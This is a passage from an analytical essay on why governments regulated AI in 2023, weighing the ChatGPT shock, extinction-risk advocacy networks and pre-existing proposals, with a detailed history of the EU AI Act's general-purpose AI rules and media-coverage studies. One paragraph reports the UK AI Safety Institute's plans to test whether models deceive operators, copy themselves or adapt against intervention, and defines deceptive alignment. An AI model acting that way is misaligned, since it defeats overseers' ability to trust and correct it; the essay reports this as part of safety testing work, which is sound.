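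Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, select for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity. The document suggests that it hoped for sympathetic applicants, but not that it told fellows what to do.

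Effective altruists were divided over the report. In the discussion under *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, some accused Politico of bad faith. Another commenter thought it quite reasonable to raise the conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. But the same commenter guessed, with 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with ordinary corporate influence in Congress.

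Critics also differed about whose interests the network served. Weiss-Blatt thought it was promoting an ideology, while Lazzaro thought Silicon Valley was trying to influence officials from the inside. Lazzaro's suspicion was understandable, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But a policy that merely protected large AI companies would not show that fear of extinction had influenced anyone.

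### How a small network could have had a large effect

There were only a dozen or so fellows, compared with 2,210 lobbyists who reported work on AI in 2023, but the fellows already worked in the offices where lobbyists had to ask for meetings. Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation and educate members of Congress about technology. At least two attended the Senate's closed AI forum that September. Supporters and critics agreed that Washington was badly short of staff who understood the subject, and one fellow's view of which risks mattered could carry great weight in an office with no other expert.

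The same legal route, a 1970 act that lets outside institutions lend people to the government, also brought experts into the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, used the act to hire his former colleague Ben Buchanan while serving under Biden between March 2021 and June 2022. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the administration first announced in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. In this case, a well-placed adviser helped make AI policy without a capability shock, but the limits were meant to hold back a rival country. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

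An outside expert can also save officials work by giving them a written plan. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, sent contacts a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the plan wasn't final.

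Scientific standing made such advice easier to accept. By then Matheny was running RAND. On 8 March 2023, before GPT-4 or the pause letter, he told a Senate committee that AI posed special challenges for national security, and he named the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats (Matheny 2023). A senator could act on that concern without holding any opinion on machines replacing humanity. After Alstott and others testified that September, the Republican senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened.

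The network's broadest effect may have been to make the subject respectable. Rozendal's argument about Bengio and Hinton describes the step before the extinction statement, when obscure researchers work out a case that eminent ones can later endorse. Such an effect would leave few traces in any particular law, which makes it plausible but very hard to test.

### Access and results

Campaigners need donors to believe that their work succeeds. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation for donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, and that more funding can increase the institute's impact. These facts about careers and budgets don't show that the fellows changed policy, since a fellow can have a successful career in government without altering any legislation.

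The critics had their own reasons to exaggerate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who accused the network of fearmongering, had co-written the 2022 Blueprint and saw other people's priorities gaining ground. He also feared that Congress would turn its attention to AI only once, and briefly. Reporters had a reason too, because a story about a hidden network of influence is more appealing than one about a fellow who spends the year on semiconductor subsidies.

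The Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that its Horizon fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chip production and research. Young's office said that its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. Heinrich's office stressed that the senator made his own decisions, Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and Rounds's did not answer. These replies are weak evidence about how much influence the fellows had, because a senator is unlikely to admit that an outsider wrote his bill.

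Advocates also gain access partly because politicians are already interested in AI. A senator who plans to legislate on AI has more use for an AI fellow than one who doesn't, so fellows would have been working around Schumer even if they had changed nobody's mind. Similarly, donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged.

Licensing is a fair test of whether advocacy changed policy, because several people in the network openly asked for it. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and Paul Scharre, a researcher at another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, also supported it. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley put it in their legislative framework, but Congress never enacted it. Sam Altman, the industry's best-known executive, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so the senators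 could have taken the idea from him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", which doesn't fit the claim that companies and campaigners were working from one plan.

The Future of Life Institute had a similar experience. Tegmark attended the Senate forum, but after senators published their roadmap for AI policy, the institute was still asking for a central federal authority over advanced AI, protection for whistleblowers and strict liability for developers.

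### What the pause letter changed

The letter's central demand for a pause failed, and laboratories were still pressing ahead six months later. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* nevertheless concluded that the organisers might be succeeding in the longer term. It credited the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It also pointed to worried answers in opinion polls, voluntary safety commitments by companies at the White House, and regulators from Europe to China who were rushing to finish their rules.

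The claim about public debate is believable. The regulators are a much weaker example of the letter's influence, since the European and Chinese rules both originated before it. By late May, Sunak was discussing existential threats with company heads, so the subject had become acceptable at the top of at least one government. The letter was one of several possible causes of that change.

Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, claimed less influence for it than one might expect. He told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for more from the British summit and from American legislation in 2024, which never came. His disappointment is more informative than a boast would have been. He also cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow AI down if they want to. He was right about that, but the example is weak evidence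 that open letters work.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter's signatories had hurt their own cause. He said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade by implying that only they cared about humanity. He was describing how people like himself received the letter, and ministers may have reacted quite differently.

Some of the strongest doubts came from people who feared extinction and wanted governments to respond. *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (Habryka and Soares, 2023) records a discussion of the autumn's events between two longtime members of the AI risk community. Oliver Habryka saw new institutions and many things with "AI safety" in their names, but "nothing actually concrete". He did not expect laboratories to scale up their models more slowly over the next year, though he was more hopeful than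 he had been nine months earlier. Nate Soares joked that the chance of success had doubled from about zero to about zero, and compared the response to the ineffectual American committee on uranium that preceded the Manhattan Project.

Both men wanted far more than any government was considering, so they judged policy by a severe standard. Someone who wants large training runs stopped might see a duty to report on them as nothing, even if advocacy had brought it about. But neither man had a motive to play down a victory for his own side, and both did see a change in attention. Habryka said that over the previous six months it had become easier to explain the problem to people. Robert Wiblin, another effective altruist, whom Weiss-Blatt quoted as evidence of the takeover, had likewise said that fears of extinction had largely won "the public debate", though he was not talking about legislation.

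### Signs of advocacy in the texts

If campaigners decided what governments did, some policies should make little sense without the extinction-risk argument. Rules on deepfakes or privacy make sense without it, and so does testing in general. One of Barnett's readers noted that China's 2023 rules also called for red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Chinese officials might have got the idea from AI safety researchers, but the reader thought it more likely that any government would see testing as common sense. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are harder to classify. Catastrophic-risk advocates pressed for them, but a defence ministry could want them for reasons unrelated to extinction.

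Sammy Martin, commenting on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, wrote that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help or adapt when people tried to intervene. The government was paying for these tests even though, according to Martin, nobody had yet found a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' goals. Martin thought this supported Barnett, since it showed a government taking the danger seriously. I think it supports the campaigners more, because officials would hardly have got the idea for such tests from using ChatGPT. The institute also intended to work with Apollo Research, which was already worried about deception by AI.

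A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* accepted that a local campaign group had probably contributed to the Australian government's interest in a safety institute. But officials mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs, so the commenter suspected that the government might have made the same decision without the group.

The other kind of evidence would be a path from an advocate to a text, and the best American candidate is RAND's part in Biden's order. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that Bordelon had found RAND's "fingerprints" on the order. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited Bordelon and wrote that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, above all for Section 4, which covers safety standards and reports from developers of powerful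 models. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony of 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it. By Cruz's account, RAND's spokesman had described a smaller role, that of giving initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz was attacking the order as a plan for censorship, so his summary warrants some caution. The six matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because Alstott may have recommended to the Senate what he already knew the White House was drafting, or what he had helped draft himself. The written drafts are stronger evidence, because officials rarely receive "substantial" text from outsiders who had no part in a policy.

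Even so, the drafts would not show who first wanted the rules. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, and their former colleagues might have already decided to regulate the most capable models and then turned to experts they knew. Biden's stated reasons don't settle the question either. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order itself, he said that the "rapid speed" of AI's progress compelled the country to lead. In the White House's *House Document 118-75*, his message to Congress, he cited the threat of cyberattacks to justify new record-keeping on foreign customers of American cloud services. But he was extending an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, so he would have given that reason whatever had persuaded him to act.

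## The view that the shock opened a window for prepared proposals

A third view is that the capability shock explains the timing of what governments did in 2023, while the content came from proposals that officials, experts and campaigners already had. For example, if RAND's drafts for the White House shaped Biden's order, they could do so because they already existed when officials went looking for text. On this view, the campaigners' most useful work came before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and some obscure consultation responses from 2021 may have mattered more than the famous letters.

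### Kingdon's three streams

The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who tried to explain in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly take up a subject they have neglected for years. He described three streams. The problem stream consists of the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of solutions, which civil servants, academics and lobbyists may refine for a decade before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes who is in office, what interest groups want and how politicians perceive the national mood.

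The streams run largely independently, and major change becomes possible when they meet. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, an "opportunity for advocates of proposals to push their pet solutions" (quoted by the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners). Windows close quickly because attention moves on, so anyone who starts drafting after one opens will probably be too late. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who spend time and money on joining the streams. They take a solution they already favour and persuade officials that it solves the current problem.

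Kingdon built on a 1972 theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model, in which problems and solutions pile up separately and people match them when a decision comes up. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that his framework applies when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. ChatGPT created such a situation, since a teacher could see it as a way to cheat, a record company as a copyright violation, and a finance minister as a source of growth.

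### Whether ChatGPT was a focusing event

Problems often need a push before officials notice them. Kingdon called this push a focusing event and defined it loosely as a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, a specialist in disaster policy, defined a "potential focusing event" more narrowly. It is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, and concentrates that harm on a place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a standard example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

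ChatGPT easily meets Kingdon's definition, since ministers could try it themselves. It fits Birkland's less well because, although everyone learned of it at once, it had injured nobody when it became famous, and the harms it suggested did not fall on one place or group. Experts had also expected GPT-3. Birkland and his co-authors concluded in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues' *During Disaster* (2021) that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not meet his definition, partly because experts had expected a pandemic.

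The same article reviews two findings that matter more than the label. First, single events rarely open a window on their own, and experience of a problem usually has to accumulate. School shootings in the United States, for instance, get political attention but don't often change the law, because rival groups promote competing accounts of the problem. Second, how people frame an event limits which solutions officials will consider.

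The warnings of 2023 could have influenced policy through this framing. An oil spill makes the problem fairly obvious, but ministers could not tell from a chatbot's release whether to worry about homework or biological weapons. The window view is therefore compatible with the pause letter and the extinction statement having helped define the problem, even if it attributes the timing to ChatGPT.

### Companies in every stream

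Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, apply Kingdon's framework to generative AI. They treat ChatGPT's launch and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three and argue that these companies dominate it and influence the others, mainly in their own interest.

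Khanal and colleagues set out the mechanisms on a research poster. In the problem stream, the companies hire leading researchers, fund universities and control much of the advertising and search traffic that journalism depends on, so they affect which problems people hear about. In the policy stream, their products make some solutions look cheap and technically feasible. In the politics stream, they pay lobbyists, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* adds the article's example of Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had spoken publicly about the risks of the new AI systems.

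The broadest claim came two years later, in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026). The paper argued that the companies influence every stage of policymaking, in all of Kingdon's streams and across many policy fields at once, and can even change how policy windows emerge. The "super policy entrepreneur" is an ideal type, a simplified model that real companies only approximate, and the paper accepts that political institutions limit what the companies get. Taeihagh told NUS, his university in Singapore, that public backlash can still block them. He and his colleagues had expected more clashes between companies and governments, but found something closer to symbiosis.

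Companies can be active at every stage without getting what they want, so testing the claim requires a case in which their requests can be compared with what the law finally required.

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence for the window view, because its drafts show what was under consideration before and after ChatGPT. The original proposal had no good way to deal with general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can serve many uses. Risto Uuk stated the view most clearly in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, an article of 20 July 2026: "ChatGPT did not reveal this problem for the first time ..."

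Uuk has a stake in the history he tells. He heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations he credits with spotting the gap, and his biography says he helped shape the provisions in question. Readers can check most of his story against the documents.

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed to regulate AI by its use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) pointed out that the proposal relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose" to help determine whether it was high-risk. A language model has no single intended purpose, because the same model can draft a love letter or assess a loan application.

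The public consultation on the proposed EU AI Act closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses, according to JD Supra. The Future of Life Institute's response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is dated 4 August. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a set of course notes on the paper, the response asked the EU to account for AI's full and future risks and gave the example of bias in GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with violence.

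Researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, some from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the point more directly in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They noted that a company might adapt GPT-3 for medical or legal decisions, and that the proposal left unclear whether that company or the original developer had to comply. They urged the Commission to deal with such systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also suggested that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day record the computing resources used to train each model.

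In November 2021, Slovenia, then chair of the Council of the EU (the body of national governments), proposed rules that favoured developers. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), releasing a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any duty under the law. The duties would fall on anyone who put the system to a high-risk use. Uuk writes that Slovenia floated the idea of separate treatment for general-purpose AI, but doesn't mention that the treatment was an exemption. The Brussels Privacy Hub read the text at the time as excluding all such systems.

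After France took over the chair, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted the exemption in the Slovenian text and inserted three new articles. Developers of general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses would have to manage risks, document their systems, keep the documents for ten years, meet standards of accuracy and security, and help the firms that built on their work. They would check their own compliance. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt, as were developers that in good faith ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions.

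That same month the Future of Life Institute published its own legal text. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) went further than France on several points, proposing that developers be required to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and submit to an outside assessor before release. Its arguments were typical of product regulation. It argued that general-purpose systems had spread extremist content and leaked personal data, that a chatbot built on GPT-3 had told someone to commit suicide, and that small European firms could not meet legal obligations that belonged with large American developers. None of its arguments relied on the dangers that later made the institute famous. It also noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had already proposed a version of its definition.

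The Council of the EU settled its position in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) records that the vote was unanimous. Some of the duties for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI, but the Commission would work out the details later. The text had been in drafting for a year, so ChatGPT can't have been its origin.

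Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT "kicked that debate into higher gear", according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. By March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk when they produced complex text without human oversight. In June Parliament instead adopted a tiered plan. Developers of "foundation models" would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that the output was machine-generated and summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

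Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after what *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls a 36-hour marathon. The deal gave all developers of general-purpose models basic duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" got heavier duties, including adversarial testing (red teaming), reporting serious incidents and protecting against cyberattack.

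A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Commission can change this threshold or designate a model on its own initiative, and that the developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it should not be classified as having systemic risk.

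| Element of the final rules | Where it first appeared | Before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition that general-purpose AI did not fit the proposal | Consultation, August 2021 | Yes |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose AI | French text, May 2022 | Yes |
| Governments' agreement to such duties | Council position, December 2022 | In substance |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Parliament's text, June 2023 | No |
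| Training computation as something to record | Cambridge response, August 2021 | Yes |
| Training computation as a legal threshold | Negotiations, late 2023 | No |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Negotiations, late 2023 | No |

### How well Uuk's account holds up

Uuk is right that people had found the gap long before ChatGPT. His phrase "politically impossible to ignore" is less accurate, because governments hadn't been ignoring it. The biggest change in the whole history, from exempting developers to imposing duties on them, came between November 2021 and May 2022, when few voters had used a language model. Campaigners were also active. The Future of Life Institute lists a civil society letter on general-purpose AI from October 2022, and the Mozilla Foundation called the question "hotly debated" in a post whose examples were GPT-3 and three image generators.

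ChatGPT made the policy choices more consequential and increased the number of options. Without it, the EU would probably still have put some duties on these developers, but in the vaguer form that the Council had agreed.

The people who negotiated for Parliament, or worked beside those who did, describe a messier process than Uuk's description of institutions adapting to technology. Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, gave the most systematic account, which Gstrein and colleagues summarise. Parliament wanted to spread responsibility along the whole chain from the original developer to the final user, so that somebody would catch problems such as biased language early. Gstrein and colleagues also cite Zenner as saying that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. This doesn't contradict Uuk, since legislators can know about a gap and still be surprised when 100 million people start using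 a product that falls into it.

Voss thought his colleagues were overreacting. He said the plan to treat chatbots as high-risk "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". His objection carries some weight because he had wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed, and the shock led to a stronger version of that idea than he wanted.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, recalled that OpenAI's representatives showed her what ChatGPT could do, told her that the company did all it could to make AI safe, and asked for flexibility. Members of Microsoft's ethics team pressed for voluntary commitments. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI registered by members of Parliament in March 2023 alone. Of the 277 meetings registered that year up to October, about two-thirds were with companies and trade associations.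 The group attributes Parliament's retreat from the high-risk label to this lobbying. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained that the June text was much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose systems.

ChatGPT therefore made legislators more eager to regulate language models, but it also gave the companies more reason to oppose regulation. An account in which the shock only opened a window for prepared proposals leaves out the second effect.

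### Whose proposals they were

The proposals of 2021 and 2022 complicate the argument over advocacy. The Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre both exist largely because of worries about catastrophe, but their proposals to Brussels on general-purpose AI dealt mainly with unclear liability, bias and misuse. The Cambridge response came closest to those worries when it suggested adding "alignment", the field's term for making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, to an article on technical robustness.

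If these submissions influenced the drafters, people worried about extinction helped to write the law without persuading anyone of that risk. That would be a success for the advocates as an organised group, but it would be almost no evidence of whether governments respond to warnings of catastrophe.

Other groups also opposed exempting general-purpose AI from the law. The institute's 2022 paper drew on work by ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, which feared that an exemption would badly hurt small businesses. The AI Now Institute published a brief with Gebru, Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz and others, which argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt. More than 50 people and organisations endorsed the brief. Because so many groups made the same demand for different reasons, the result may have been the same without any one of them.

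By July 2023 the institute had a new justification for its old demand for a strong law. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) opened with the safety warnings that "eminent pioneers" of AI were issuing and said that these underlined the need for such a law. Kingdon would expect this of a policy entrepreneur, who keeps the same solution but changes the problem to suit the moment.

### What would count against the view

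Kingdon's framework is hard to prove wrong, because a law's passage can be taken as evidence that the three streams met and its failure as evidence that one was missing. Critics have complained for years that researchers who apply the framework use the same terms but define them differently. A handbook chapter, *The garbage can model*, finds that the theory behind the framework is better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why. That is a serious limitation for a view meant to explain the content of policy as well as its timing.

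This view can be tested by listing the proposals available on 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, and checking whether later policies came from that list. The EU's basic duties did, but the systemic-risk tier mostly did not, since neither the French text nor the institute's included such a tier. Defenders of the view can reply that the drafters borrowed the phrase. According to Carey, "systemic risk" already had a legal meaning in European financial regulation, and the EU's law on online platforms used it for the largest platforms and search engines. But drafters can find a precedent for nearly any phrase, so if a borrowed phrase counts as a prepared proposal, almost any policy would fit the view.

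The tier looks more like something written quickly to fill a gap. Carey describes its incorporation as hasty and argues that the law leaves the existence and scope of these risks unresolved. Drafts followed one another in the final days, and the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December, still had brackets around duties for open-source models two days before the deal. Much of the detail went into a code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped draft and the EU published only in July 2025. This can fit Kingdon's theory if the window opened before a solution was finished, but then preparation explains less of what governments did.

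A second test is whether the important moves came after the shock, as they should have if it determined when governments acted. France's reversal came six months before it. Kingdon allowed for windows that open on a schedule, such as when a law is due for renewal, and the AI Act was already moving through the legislature for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. So in the EU, the Commission opened the window by proposing the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT changed which proposals could be adopted. Italy's block on ChatGPT suggests that a regulator with existing powers may not need a window.

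A third test is whether ready proposals win. The institute had complete legal wording for mandatory outside assessment in May 2022, six months before the shock, and the proposal still lost. Having a text ready got an idea considered, but the choice among ready texts depended on other factors, including national industrial interests. France wrote the first duties for these developers in 2022 but resisted strict ones in late 2023, when it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral.

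The change between June and December 2023 is the hardest part to explain on this view. In June, Parliament's list of risks ranged from fundamental rights to the environment. The final law kept such concerns but reserved its heaviest duties for the most capable models, and its systemic risks, as Uuk describes them, include large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. ChatGPT was available throughout, so the shock alone can't explain the change. The warnings of catastrophe might, but so might the influence of companies. In September, Google had told governments that the law should focus "only on the most capable foundation models" in high-risk uses. A tier for a handful of the largest models suited both people who feared catastrophe and developers who wanted everything else left alone.

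### Companies behind both the shock and the warnings

Kingdon assumed that problems, solutions and politics develop as separate streams and that a focusing event comes from outside them, like an earthquake. In 2023 OpenAI, which had caused the shock, was also a source of the warnings, since its head signed the extinction statement alongside two of his main rivals. The companies' employees and lobbyists also advised governments on what to do. Khanal and colleagues are right that this makes the streams less independent.

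The companies probably did not stage the episode. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, which would have been an unusual way to start a political campaign, and the campaigners had already been making their case for years.

The companies' conduct was still hard to reconcile with their warnings. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, on the paradox of developers who warn regulators of great dangers while they "aggressively compete in the race for increasingly capable models". Shortly before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had argued in Brussels that the EU should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. In the spring of 2023, around the time Altman signed the extinction statement, he said that OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the new rules, and then withdrew the threat.

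One reading is that the warnings were self-serving. The statement on extinction committed its signatories to nothing, made their products sound powerful and turned attention towards future models and away from copyright and bias in current ones. Another reading is that the warnings were sincere, since a person can fear future systems and still think a particular European article badly drafted. Lobbying records can't distinguish the two, because sincere and cynical executives would both have objected to costly rules.

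For explaining policy, the effect of the company heads' warnings matters more than their motives. The warnings carried authority because they sounded like admissions about the executives' own work, but the executives had this authority partly because they had built the technology that everyone was talking about. In the terms of the worked example, their warnings belong to the joint effect. It is much easier to imagine 2023 with ChatGPT and silent executives than to imagine the executives getting the same attention without ChatGPT.

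The companies were present at every stage, as Khanal and colleagues say, but the final AI Act suggests that their power had limits. They lost some of the arguments they cared about most. They wanted duties to fall on applications, but the law put duties on models. Google and Microsoft asked negotiators to drop the requirement to disclose copyrighted training material, and Meta also objected to it, but every developer of a general-purpose model must now publish a summary of its training content. The companies did avoid the high-risk label that Parliament's negotiators had wanted for chatbots in March 2023.

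## Whether attention followed the technology or the warnings

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, sixteen weeks before the date on the pause letter, 22 March 2023. The large open letters had not yet appeared in those weeks, so they can't explain any attention that AI gained then. They might explain a rise that came only in April and May, but so might GPT-4, which came out eight days before the pause letter's date.

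The gap between the shock and the letters still contained some warnings. On 18 February 2023, the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an opinion piece that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, arguing that ChatGPT was only a small step from artificial general intelligence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) uses the piece as its example of writing about long-term risk.

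### Six times as many articles

The most detailed count of news coverage comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, mostly American, British and Indian, for the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. After removing duplicates and pages whose text never mentioned AI, they had 5,846 articles. They then used software to label the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each described, such as a warning, a theft or an attack.

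Two of these labels can apply to a sentence that isn't about AI doing harm, such as one about a bank using AI to stop a theft. The researchers therefore also took 400 sentences with danger language, half from before the release and half from after, and had two people independently judge whether AI was the source of the danger, a remedy for it, or neither.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
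|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (first coder) | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (second coder) | 31% | 67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats (first coder) | 13% | 28% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats (second coder) | 16% | 30.5% |
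| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | 15 | 100 |

The abstract gives the growth in media attention as "tenfold", but the body of the paper gives it as "more than 6 times", and the monthly averages support the lower figure. Even that may be a little high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

Most of the increase in articles mentioning danger came from the growth in coverage overall. Multiplying the average number of articles a month by the share with danger language gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and 377 after it. Had the share stayed at 37.7 per cent, the growth in coverage alone would have raised the number to 317, which accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. Each article was only somewhat more likely to mention danger than before, but daily news readers came across the subject far more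 often.

The hand-coded sentences changed more. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before ChatGPT and about two-thirds afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this change to specific misuses, above all fraud and abuse. Journalists had worried about deepfakes throughout the year, but text generators added concerns about cheating in school exams and more convincing email scams. People could imagine these misuses after an afternoon with the chatbot, without an open letter to warn them.

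Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled their share, and labels for "warning" tripled their share of all labels. Both changes would fit an explanation based on the warnings. But the software counted an artist who warned against image generators in the same way as a scientist who warned of extinction. The proportion of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence also stayed at about 1.9 per cent, and a press preoccupied with loss of control would presumably have used the term more. This last piece of evidence is only suggestive, because one can write about extinction without the term, as the Center for AI Safety did in its statement.

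The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the statement can have had almost no effect on these figures. The pause letter could have had some, since the press covered it for the last nine of the 26 weeks, but the published averages combine those nine weeks with the seventeen before them. Splitting the 26 weeks at 29 March would be easy and useful, and the researchers offer their data on request.

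The changing mix of outlets is also a problem. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before ChatGPT's release, and the Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. If these outlets wrote more anxiously than Forbes, which already covered AI heavily, the overall tone would darken even if no outlet changed its own tone. Ryazanov and colleagues make no formal causal claim, although they think the release almost certainly explains the growth in coverage.

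### When the attention arrived

In the sample that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, the number of articles first showed a clear increase around the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. That was almost four months before the date on the pause letter, so the letters can't have started the rise, though they may have added to it in the spring.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, but only 74 that were about it. Three readers judged whether risk was central to each of the 74 and, if so, whether it was short-term (a concrete problem, such as biased facial recognition) or long-term (a hypothetical or existential one). They classed 31 as short-term, 11 as long-term and 32 as neither.

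The number of pieces began to climb in January 2023, before the letters. Coverage of short-term risk then grew much faster than coverage of long-term risk, even though the period includes both letters and the months of argument that followed. The warnings also had Swedish advocates, including Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, and Olle Häggström, a mathematician well known for writing about the dangers of AI.

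No politician or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. Academics in other fields wrote most of them, and a single mathematician wrote four. When Swedish politicians wrote about AI, they mostly didn't discuss risk at all. With so few articles, one prolific writer can create an apparent trend, but the articles give little sign that the warnings had won over politicians.

Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen of English-language news from 2010 onwards, in which 47 per cent of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks such as surveillance, disinformation and biased data. Such mentions were already declining by 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They also cite Xian and others, who found that coverage of generative AI jumped both at technical breakthroughs and during policy debates. The effect of policy debates is a reason to be cautious about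 interpreting coverage from late 2023, when governments were creating some of the news.

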